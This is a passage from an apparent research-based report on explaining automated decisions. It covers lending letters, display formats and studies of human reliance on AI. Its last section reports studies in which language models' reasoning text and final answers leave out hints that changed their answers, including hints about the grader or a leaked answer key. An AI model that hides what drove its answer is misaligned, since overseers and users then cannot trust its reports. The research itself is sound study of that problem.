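Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a different kind of notice, the counterfactual explanation, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted it to help people understand a decision, give them grounds for contesting it, and show them what they could change to get a better result next time. They argued that it could do all of this without requiring the company to reveal its model or the recipient to understand it.

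One decision usually has many counterfactuals, so they proposed giving the nearest one, meaning the smallest change that produces the desired output. Changes to different inputs are hard to compare because, for example, income and missed payments have different units. They therefore divided each change by how much that input typically varies among the people in the data, then added up the results. They measured typical variation by the median absolute deviation, which is the distance from the middle value within which half of the people fall.

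Suppose that this is 16 thousand for income and one for missed payments. Our applicant earns 30 thousand and has missed two payments, and she could have reached the pass mark of 50 in any of these ways:

| What would have got her approved | Change in income ÷ 16 | Change in missed payments ÷ 1 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 52 thousand, two missed payments | 1.375 | 0 | 1.375 |
| Income of 36 thousand, one missed payment | 0.375 | 1 | 1.375 |
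| Income of 30 thousand, no missed payments | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The lender can now write, "You would have been approved with an income of 52 thousand." This is short and needs no statistics. Unlike the American notice, it also gives her a number to compare with what she expects to earn.

### Where the advice fails

The top two rows of the table are equally near, so the lender can't use the method to choose which to send. A small change in how much the other applicants' incomes vary would break the tie. If the typical variation were 15 thousand instead of 16, the second row would be nearer, and at 17 thousand the first would be. The applicant's advice would then depend on the spread of other people's incomes, which has nothing to do with what she can do herself.

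Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals for this reason. That helps, but the lender still chooses which ones to give. If a learned model penalises her postcode, the lender can send three true counterfactuals about income and missed payments and leave out the one about her postcode, which might support a legal challenge.

The second row also requires undoing a missed payment, which is impossible. Developers can set their software to keep certain inputs fixed, and she would then see only the first row, a pay rise of 73%. She could reasonably conclude that applying again is pointless.

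She would be wrong, because missed payments drop off the record. Suppose the lender counts only those from the last three years, and hers were 30 months and 10 months ago. If she pays on time from now on, the older one drops off in six months, and she will then need an income of 36 thousand. The other drops off in 26 months, when her present income will be enough. The bottom row of the table, which the formula ranks last, therefore needs no pay rise. Those two dates are probably the most useful thing the lender can send her, but the scoring software can't work them out without the dates of the missed payments and the three-year rule.

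We shouldn't discard impossible changes altogether, because they can still help her contest the decision. "You would have been approved with no missed payments" is useless as advice, but if she has never missed a payment, it shows her exactly what to dispute. If she learns that people in another postcode would have been approved, she can do little about it except move house, but a regulator might be able to act on that information.

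The advice can also go out of date, because a counterfactual describes the model that made the decision and lenders revise their models. If the applicant waits 26 months, keeps her record clean and scores 55, but the lender has meanwhile raised the pass mark to 56, it refuses her again even though she did everything its letter implied. The nearest counterfactuals are the most fragile because they land exactly on the pass mark. With 36 thousand and one missed payment she scores 50, so the lender would refuse her if it raised the pass mark to 51.

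The lender could suggest a safer target, such as an income of 40 thousand with one missed payment, which scores 52. This target is higher than the current formula requires, so the lender would have to label it as advice about the future rather than the reason for the refusal. Better still, the lender could promise to apply the current formula if she returns by a certain date, though that promise would hurt the lender if the formula turned out to be bad. Without such a promise, the lender should at least warn her in the letter that the rules may change.

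### Explanations make unfavourable decisions easier to accept

So far the test has been whether the applicant can use the explanation. Several experiments have instead measured whether people accept the decision.

UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports a study, run with Trinity College Dublin, of 859 adults in the UK. They imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. All three groups answered on seven-point scales.

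| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked); 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These differences are large for a few lines of text, but the average participant who received an explanation still leaned towards appealing, scoring above 4, the middle of the scale. Participants only imagined losing their case, and a person actually facing eviction may react differently.

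In the other large study, researchers at Macquarie and Monash universities in Australia studied how 1,107 delivery riders reacted when an AI system fined them, according to the Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo. The researchers varied the explanation in two ways. It was either factual (the delivery was late, so the rules required a fine) or counterfactual (the rider would have avoided the fine by accepting only orders they could finish on time). It also either gave details of the rider's own case, such as a delay of 3 minutes 15 seconds, or stated the general rule that late deliveries lead to fines.

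Counterfactual explanations and personal details each made riders more willing to accept the fine, but riders resisted it when the researchers combined the two. The researchers attributed this to cognitive overload, arguing that people's limited working memory makes it hard to process a hypothetical situation and detailed data together.

The riders may simply have resented the explanations. Overload is also possible, but two short sentences are not much to remember. "You were 3 minutes 15 seconds late, and you should have turned the order down" is a rebuke, particularly to someone who couldn't have known that the restaurant would be slow. The newspaper reports that riders found the explanations confusing or saw them as needless interference. Confusion fits overload, but the complaint about interference sounds more like resentment. Testing a long counterfactual that didn't blame the rider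 would help to distinguish overload from resentment.

This result is a problem for our lender, whose most useful advice is both counterfactual and personal. But the riders were rating how acceptable the fine was, and they might have found it unacceptable and still learned how to avoid another. A loan applicant may also be more willing than a fined rider to hear what would have changed the decision, because she wants to get a loan next time.

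Patients are in a similar position to the applicant. In *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence Preferences During Diagnosis* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients considered clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning. Perhaps patients want to know what they could do differently, while doctors want to know whether the diagnosis makes medical sense. Satisfaction is a poor guide to understanding, though, so the finding is better evidence of what patients want than of what would help them.

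### Whether fewer appeals is a success

Some of the decisions are wrong, and appeals are one of the few ways to find out which. The people best placed to notice an error are those whose data the software got wrong. A court or a lender might conclude from the UK study that explanations save money by reducing appeals, but fewer appeals could also leave more wrong decisions undetected.

In a hypothetical case, the lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and every wrongly refused person who appeals gets the loan. The lender tries two letters. One is warm and reassuring, and halves the rate of appeals among everyone who receives it. The other lists the entries the software used, so most people with a wrong entry spot it, and most people whose entries are right see that they have no case.

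| | No explanation | Reassuring letter | Letter that lists the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals by the 50 people wrongly refused | 20 | 10 | 45 |
| Appeals by the 950 people rightly refused | 380 | 190 | 95 |
| All appeals | 400 | 200 | 140 |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 30 | 40 | 5 |

Both letters reduce appeals, but the reassuring letter leaves ten more people wrongly without a loan than sending no letter would. A manager who counted only total appeals would miss this and call both letters a success. The UK study's published results give only the average intention to appeal in each group, so we can't tell from them which kind of letter the study's explanations resemble.

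A serious reply to this comes from research on procedural justice. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have found that people care about how an authority treats them as well as about whether they win, and that they accept a loss more readily if they think the process was fair. On this view, an explanation is part of treating people decently, and they are owed one even if it changes nothing. Appeals also take time and money and cause worry, and most of the appeals in our example would fail, so an explanation that spares someone a hopeless appeal helps them.

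The UK study partly supports this reply. Its researchers found that explanations built trust by making the process seem fairer, and that feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, argues that an explanation signals that the court respects people's need to understand the decision.

But if people respond to an explanation mainly because it signals respect, its content may hardly matter. A placebo explanation, which has the form of an explanation but no useful information, might signal just as much respect. None of the three groups received one, so we don't know. People can also feel respected by a process that treats them badly. CK could have been satisfied with a polite letter about equal weighting and a very good score and still have had no phone contract.

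The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that the main purpose of the right to an explanation of an automated decision is to let people give their view of the decision and contest it. A letter that makes the applicant feel better about a wrong refusal works against that purpose. The procedural-justice argument is a good reason to write to her courteously and to explain correct refusals as carefully as wrong ones, but it doesn't justify treating a lack of appeals as evidence that the letter is good.

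### A specification for the applicant

The lender can now write down what the letter has to contain for each thing the applicant may want to do.

| What she may want to do | What the letter needs |
|---|---|
| Correct an entry | The income and missed payments that the lender used, which bank reported each payment and when, and how to report a mistake |
| Contest the decision | Her score and the pass mark, how the formula produced the score, what the officer checked, and the name of someone who can overturn the refusal |
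| Apply again | The date on which each missed payment lapses, the income she would need on each date, and how long the lender will keep to the present formula |

This is a lot for one page, and the riders' reaction suggests that the lender shouldn't send everything at once. The entries should come first, because advice about reapplying in 26 months is pointless if the missed payments aren't hers. The lender could put the dates on a second page or leave them out until she has confirmed that the entries are right.

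The lender can then test the letter with volunteers before sending it to real applicants. Each volunteer gets a made-up payment history and a refusal letter, and half of the letters contain an entry that the history contradicts. The lender counts how many people with a wrong entry report it and how many of the others report an error that isn't there. To test the letter's advice, it asks the volunteers whose letters are correct for the earliest date on which they could expect approval at their present income. Volunteers can also rate how fairly they feel the lender treated them, but the lender shouldn't let a high rating make up for unreported errors.

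## Choose a form the reader can check

The applicant can read her letter twice and show it to her brother, but the loan officer has four minutes per file. He needs an explanation that helps him quickly tell a right refusal from a wrong one. The lender has to decide how many facts to put on his screen and whether to show them as a bar chart, a table or a paragraph.

### Match the display to the task

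Cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey published in 1991, holds that people perform better when information is presented in a form that suits their task. A table should work best for symbolic tasks, in which people pick out particular values. A graph or tree diagram should work better for spatial tasks, in which people look for relations in the data, as Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*. Haag notes that when the form doesn't suit the task, readers have to convert the information in their heads, which takes effort and can make them perform worse.

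Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, tested the theory on 128 MBA students. The materials redrawn in *Decision making with visualizations* show a year of deposits and withdrawals as a graph or a table. Students did markedly better on symbolic tasks when the form matched the task. The theory did less well on spatial questions, which students answered more accurately from tables than from graphs. They also preferred tables, but Vessey and Galletta advise designers to study the task rather than try to satisfy individual managers' wishes.

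The officer's task is symbolic. He has to find a wrong entry, correct it and work out the new score. The attribution chart suits this badly, since its −8 can lead him to a corrected score of 47 instead of 55. A table of the formula's own points avoids that mistake:

| Entry | Value used | Points | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 40 | |
| Income | 30 thousand | +15 | Payslips, page 4 |
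| Missed payments | 2 | −16 | Credit report, page 9 |
| Score (pass mark 50) | | 39 | |

If the two payments belong to someone else, he crosses out −16 and gets 55. A manager who wants to know whether refusals cluster in certain towns would probably do better with a map, because that task is spatial.

Keller and colleagues point out that much of the evidence for cognitive fit comes from simple studies in which people only had to find and read information. The theory also doesn't cover how much to show or how readers differ, and it assumes that people will use the display.

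### Checking must cost less than doing the task

Format can also affect how hard people try. *The Effect of Task Demands and Graphical Format on Information Processing Strategies* reports a laboratory experiment suggesting that format influences which strategy people choose by changing how much mental effort each one takes and how much it helps.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people with AI support can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it with almost no effort. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

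Suppose the officer has four minutes but needs six to find the evidence for both entries in a long file. He can read a bar chart in ten seconds, but it doesn't shorten the check, so he will often accept the refusal. Page numbers might cut the check to one minute. The scoring software never receives the bank's letter, so it can't give a page number for it, but a search for the bank's name could list every page that mentions the bank.

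Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the path to that exit.

| Study | New participants | What the researchers varied | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze; path highlighted or not shown | The path reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes |
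| 2 | 170 | Path highlighted on the maze or written beside it ("left, up, right") | Over-reliance was higher with the written path |
| 3 | 31 | How obvious the AI's error was | No over-reliance when the path changed colour after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | The larger bonus reduced over-reliance |
| 5 | 76 | Difficulty of the maze and of the explanation | People valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation easier |

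The results fit the account well. In the smallest mazes, people could easily find the exit, so a highlighted path saved them little effort. In the largest, following the path was much quicker than searching. Participants had to trace the written version of the route square by square, and in exploratory analyses it did no better than AI-only support.

The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, though. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the path to the end would find the mistake. Few real explanations reveal errors so reliably. The zero in study 3 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from 15 people who saw about three wrong answers each.

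### Explanations that let the reader verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more broadly in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard mathematical puzzle, which may take a long time to find but is quick to check.

One review collected 29 results from experiments on AI-assisted decisions. For each result, it examined whether the explanation let the person verify the AI's advice, and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

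| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Did the team beat both the person and the AI? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but it also did so with the AI's answer and confidence alone | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The five successes came from trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. The 21 failures include a lending experiment that used feature attributions.

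The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification after the results had been published, so they could easily have called an explanation verifiable because it had worked. One of the five successes is the maze research itself, so it doesn't provide separate support. A better test would have other people judge the explanations before anyone knew the outcomes.

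Their argument does explain why the same form can work for one task and fail for another. Suppose an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. The reader can confirm the answer at once. Now suppose it calls a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me". The reviewer wrote those words but went on to say that the film was terrible. To discover this, the reader has to read the whole review.

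Supporters of feature attribution can reply that it sometimes exposes a bad reason for an AI's answer. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, a radiologist should be suspicious. Fok and Weld accept this but think it rarely helps, because AI systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons. The AI's diagnosis may also be right even when its reason is bad, so the radiologist still has to examine the scan.

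People who spot an AI's mistake still have to find the right answer themselves. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time, with explanations that always let people know when to accept its answer. Someone who solves 80% of the problems alone would reach 82% with its help (10% from the AI, plus 80% of the remaining 90%). Someone who solves 50% alone would reach only 55%.

Some answers can't be verified when the decision is made. Our officer can check whether a missed payment belongs to the applicant, but no explanation can show him whether she will repay the loan. The lender should therefore ask him to check the entries and the arithmetic, and should use its own repayment records to judge how well the formula predicts defaults.

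Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. If the screen points the officer to the bank's letter, he can act on the letter whether or not it affected the score. Their argument holds for the officer's narrow task, but not for an auditor's.

### Three experiments on pictures and arguments

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared several forms of support on visual puzzles and logic questions. The participants, science and engineering students, earned money for each correct answer.

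In the first experiment, 27 students solved up to 16 puzzles by choosing the picture that completed a pattern. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a heatmap or a few lines of text from a language model. They could change their answer at each step.

| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

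Seeing the AI's answer made students more accurate, and the explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% before and after they saw the explanation. Some of the added confidence may have come from spending longer on the puzzle, since no students looked at it a third time without an explanation.

The second experiment used 100 students in five groups of 20. Each student solved ten hard puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. The group without AI support got 24.6% right. Of the other four groups, one saw only the AI's answer, one also saw a language-model explanation, one a heatmap, and one the probability the AI gave each option. These four groups scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them.

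Similar accuracy can hide different behaviour, though. Each group of 20 received 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so we can turn the published percentages into counts:

| | Language-model explanations | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 101 of 120 (84.2%) | 91 of 120 (75.8%) |
| Wrong answers corrected (error recovery) | 13 of 80 (16.2%) | 30 of 80 (37.5%) |
| Overall accuracy | 57.0% | 60.5% |

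Students with written explanations accepted more right answers but corrected fewer than half as many wrong ones. The explanations may have persuaded them to accept answers whether or not they were right, though the difference in error recovery across the four groups was not statistically significant (p = .055). Cohen and colleagues also chose the puzzles separately for each condition, so one group may have had an easier set. The answers also came from different systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, supplied those with written explanations, while a network trained on this type of puzzle supplied those with probabilities.

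The researchers also calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the AI had decided the cases where its top two probabilities were more than 10 points apart and the student had decided the rest. This calculation reuses the probability group's answers, so the result needs to be tested with new participants. It also addresses a different question from the lender's, because the AI would make many of the decisions instead of the person.

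The third experiment gave 80 students ten questions of the kind used in law-school admissions tests. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six. The results were very different from those on the puzzles:

| Support (20 students each) | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model explanations | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert explanations | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
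| AI-only support | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Only the students with language-model explanations did better than the AI's own 60%. They gave 48 more correct answers than the students with AI-only support. About 32 of these came from accepting right answers, which persuasive text could achieve without helping anyone check. The other 16 came from correcting wrong answers, which persuasion can't explain. The students still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

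The accuracy advantage was significant against each of the other groups. The result for error recovery is less certain. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both measures, which is unlikely unless they copied one by mistake, and they report no pairwise tests for recovery. They also had no unaided group for the logic questions, so we don't know how much the AI's answer alone helped or hurt.

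### Why text may have worked on the logic questions

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the explanations worked on the logic questions because the questions and explanations were both in words. If an explanation rejects an option because the passage says "some" and the option says "all", the reader can look for those words. An explanation that a triangle turns 90 degrees from one picture to the next is harder to check, since the reader must find each triangle and rotate it in her head.

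In the maze research, written paths led to more over-reliance than highlighted paths with the same content, so the difference must have come from the form. But a visual form isn't enough on its own. The heatmaps appeared directly on the puzzle images and didn't significantly improve accuracy over AI-only support. A heatmap marks the areas that affected the model's output, but the student needs to know the rule that links the pictures.

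Explaining text with more text isn't enough either. In an earlier experiment on logic questions, included in Fok and Weld's collection, written explanations were no more useful than the AI's confidence. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that experiment, and students who read them scored only 7 points higher than those with AI-only support.

The experiments also differed in how many options the AI explained, which may matter just as much. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences about every option on the logic questions, but on the puzzles they asked Claude for three or four lines about the option it picked. A student who suspected that the AI had picked the wrong option could therefore read about the alternatives only on the logic questions.

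Fok and Weld had predicted something similar for an imagined maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. They expected a path to the AI's chosen exit to be of little use, because it doesn't show that this exit is the nearest. The shortest paths to all three exits, they expected, would help because people could compare them.

The models differed too, and ChatGPT-5 may have written better explanations. It often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, which may be why its probabilities didn't help. All the groups were small, and the researchers didn't calculate in advance how many people they needed. Whether the explanations reflected the model's actual reasoning is a separate question.

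To separate these possibilities, researchers could use one model for both tasks and have it explain either its chosen answer or every option. If explaining every option also helped on the puzzles, shared language probably wouldn't account for the original difference. If explaining only the chosen answer worked just as well on the logic questions, the extra options probably wouldn't account for it. I suspect both matter, but Cohen and colleagues' data can't show whether they do.

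### How much to show

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) looked at two ways of simplifying an explanation. Designers can leave out parts of the system, which makes the explanation less complete, or substitute simpler reasoning for the system's own, which makes the explanation less faithful.

The researchers gave 17 people without a computer-science background up to eight song recommendations, with explanations on paper. The software found listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. The most faithful explanations showed examples of those trees, while the least faithful replaced them with a single rule about one feature, such as loudness. The most complete explanations also included an overview of the whole process.

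After each song, a researcher asked why the software had recommended it. The team scored each participant from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements minus incorrect ones. Three of the top four scores came from people who received the most faithful and complete version of the explanation. Most people who received the medium version, which the researchers had expected to work best, scored near the bottom.

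People who received faithful detail without the overview had some of the worst scores. Those who received the overview with the single rule learned more, but they trusted the explanations least. One of them couldn't understand why the software kept going back to loudness.

The study suggests that designers shouldn't assume shorter is better. But only four or five people read each version, and they had up to two hours and didn't have to accept or reject a decision. For someone with less time, more detail may only slow them down. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a user study in which people who received more relevant information took longer but performed no differently.

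The experiment by Keller and colleagues shows how to shorten an explanation without leaving out anything that affects the decision. Participants learned to classify vehicles approaching a military checkpoint as hostile or not. They used a short decision tree, a complete tree or a table, all of which gave the same classification for every vehicle.

People using the short tree first check whether the vehicle has several occupants. If it does, they classify it as not hostile and stop. Otherwise, they check whether the vehicle is slowing down, and look for other signs of a threat only if it is. The complete tree requires all three checks for every vehicle. People learned the short tree faster, applied it more accurately under time pressure, and remembered it better in a surprise test.

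This is compatible with Kulesza and colleagues' results because the short tree still covers every case and leaves out only questions whose answers can't change the classification. The lender can leave out such questions too. An applicant who earns less than 20 thousand can't reach 50 even with no missed payments, so an officer who has confirmed that income can confirm the refusal without checking her payment record.

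### A first choice of form

No type of explanation performed best on average in Haag's pooled results, so designers have to choose one for their own task. The choices below are hypotheses to test, because most are based on one or two experiments and some come from tasks quite unlike the lender's.

| What the person has to do | Form to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an entry and recalculate | A table of values and points, with page numbers | The reader needs exact numbers and a quick way to check them |
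| Find a pattern across many cases | A graph or map, compared with a table | Cognitive fit favours the graph, but tables did better in an early test |
| Check a route or an object in a picture | Marks on the picture that make errors visible | Written paths did no better than AI-only support in mazes |
| Choose between arguments in a text | A short explanation of every option | This worked best on the logic questions |
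| Confirm a fact | The relevant passage from a trusted source | The reader can verify the answer directly |
| Apply a fixed rule quickly | A short decision tree | People learned and applied it better than a complete tree |
| Predict something nobody can check yet | The AI's answer, with a probability if tests show it is accurate | An explanation can't verify the outcome |
| Learn how a system works so as to correct it | A faithful account of the whole process | Partial accounts left people with worse understanding |

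Designers may be able to use a computer model of a reader to rule out the least promising forms of explanation before recruiting anyone, though they would still need to test the rest with people. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes one that learns to use weights or rules to predict an AI's output. It fitted the answers of 340 participants better than several simpler models did.

The lender should start by giving the loan officer the table of entries and points. It should test the table against both the attribution chart and AI-only support, using files that contain wrong entries. If officers overturn no more wrong refusals with the table than with AI-only support, the lender should try another form.

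## Judge explanations written by language models

The lender could give its officer a paragraph from a language model instead of a table of points. The officer could then type any question, including "Is this refusal fair?", and get a fluent reply, whereas a table covers only the question its designer had in mind. But the reply may not describe the calculation behind the refusal, because a language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. The words "she missed too many payments" are likely to follow "we refused this loan because", whatever the real reason was.

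With the formula, the officer could at least compare the paragraph with three numbers and a pass mark. He loses that check if the lender replaces the formula with a language model that reads each applicant's whole file and recommends approval or refusal.

### Reasoning text, summaries and justifications

Many language models now work through a question at length in writing before they answer. Researchers call this writing reasoning text, a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. It can influence the answer because the model predicts each new word from the words before it.

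Users of commercial chatbots usually see what seems to be a summary of the model's reasoning text rather than the text itself. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) describe this practice at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. If a user asks "Why?" after reading the answer, the model writes a justification for an answer that is already fixed.

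Suppose the branch manager wrote "I'd turn this one down" in a note in the applicant's file. The note might appear on the second page of the reasoning text. The summary might include the income and the missed payments but leave out the note, and the justification might be based only on the missed payments. The officer could take any of these texts for the model's reasons.

Readers may even prefer the least informative explanation. Palod and colleagues recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model whose reasoning text is public. Participants who read a justification said in 83.0% of cases that it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the raw reasoning text. But the justifications came from a different model,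 which was given R1's answers and argued for them, so it could not report how R1 had worked.

### Hints that the text leaves out

Researchers can test for omissions by adding information to the input that changes the model's answer. The lender could run its model on the applicant's file with and without the manager's note. If the model recommends approval without the note and refusal with it, a faithful explanation of the refusal should mention the note.

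Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added cues to questions, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answer across worked examples. The cues changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations didn't mention the cues.

Those models came before the ones that developers train specifically to reason. In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested two of the newer kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Anthropic's researchers concluded that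 reading this text can reveal some undesirable behaviour but can't rule it out.

Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, or 29% of the runs with hints, the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

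DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost double its score in Anthropic's. Young thinks the difference arose partly because his hints were more explicit. The result also depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint, as a second, automated check of the same answers shows:

| What the hint claimed about the wrong answer | Claude Sonnet 4's verdict | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
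| A Stanford professor believed it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data listed it as the key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had found it by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the first check, Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The second check accepted any text containing certain phrases, such as "the professor said", and sent the rest to a panel of three models. A text that mentions the professor, argues from chemistry and ends with the professor's answer passes the second check but may fail the first. The lender should use the first, stricter check, because the officer learns much less from "The manager has left a note" than from "The recommendation is refusal because of the manager's note."

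Both sets of percentages are approximate. Young counted every switch to the suggested answer as an effect of the hint, but a model may sometimes switch by chance, and then there is no influence to report.

The final answer mentions the hints even less than the reasoning does, so the many users who read only the answer are unlikely to learn about them. In a rough keyword count, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts and 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. Length may also explain part of the gap, since a long text is more likely than a short answer to contain a keyword.

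### Steps that don't lead to the answer

Reasoning text can mention every important fact and still mislead readers about how the model used those facts. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning text of two models and had the models regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted one. They then showed 80 people a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four it depended on. Participants answered 50 questions each and were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

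In one example, from a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though most of us would probably choose the one that gives the length of each sprint.

This test is demanding, and its results may reflect wording more than reasoning. "60 m" was still in the problem, so deleting a sentence may only have changed the order in which the model went through the facts. The result is good evidence that people can't reconstruct how a model uses its reasoning text. But the models solved all the problems correctly, so the result doesn't show that people would miss an error in the arithmetic.

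In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) turn the same comparison into a measure. For each step, they identify the earlier steps a reader would need in order to accept it. They measure how much information the model draws from those steps when it predicts the new one (D₂), and how much additional information it draws from the other earlier steps (D₁). The unfaithful share is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

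Suppose the lender's model writes first that the applicant has missed two payments, second that the manager has doubts, and third that two missed payments are too many, so the lender should refuse. The third step needs only the first. If the model draws 3 bits of information from the missed payments and 2 from the manager's doubts when it writes the third step, the unfaithful share of that step is 2/5, or 40%.

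On mathematics problems and questions that required several facts, Liu and colleagues found that the model's predictions tended to be more uncertain when its final step was less faithful. Unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related to wrong answers. The officer therefore can't treat a faithful account as a sign that the recommendation is right, but it may still help him find the mistake when the recommendation is wrong.

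Asking the model to justify its steps may only produce more text. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes a 2026 experiment in which DeepSeek-V3.2 classified 100 short texts as positive or negative. When the researchers asked it to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but a measure of how much the answer depended on the steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. The experiment tested one model on one simple task, but the result fits other research cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). That research used models' internal activity to show that they can reach an answer early and continue producing reasoning text.

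*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) sensibly concludes from such findings that researchers who use reasoning text as evidence should test whether it represents the process that produced the answer, and report the result. It also cites training methods that make the answer depend more on the reasoning steps.

### How readers respond to fluent text

Whether fluent text helps or harms its readers depends a great deal on whether the answer it supports is right.

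In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether 20 claims each were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, and half were false. One group of 16 had no help, another read ten Wikipedia passages, and a third read an explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

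| Participants' accuracy | No help | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Claims ChatGPT got right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Claims ChatGPT got wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

People with explanations took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for those who read the passages, and were no less accurate overall. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people with no help. Some said its explanations were convincing because they quoted the passages, even where the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

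No group saw only ChatGPT's verdict, so the harm may have come from the verdict rather than the explanation. Later experiments examined features of the explanations' text, starting with length.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. The models were right on 50 to 63% of the questions. The 122 people who read ordinary explanations tended to overestimate that accuracy. The other 179 read versions that the researchers had varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. If a manager asks for fuller explanations, officers may therefore become more certain of wrong refusals.

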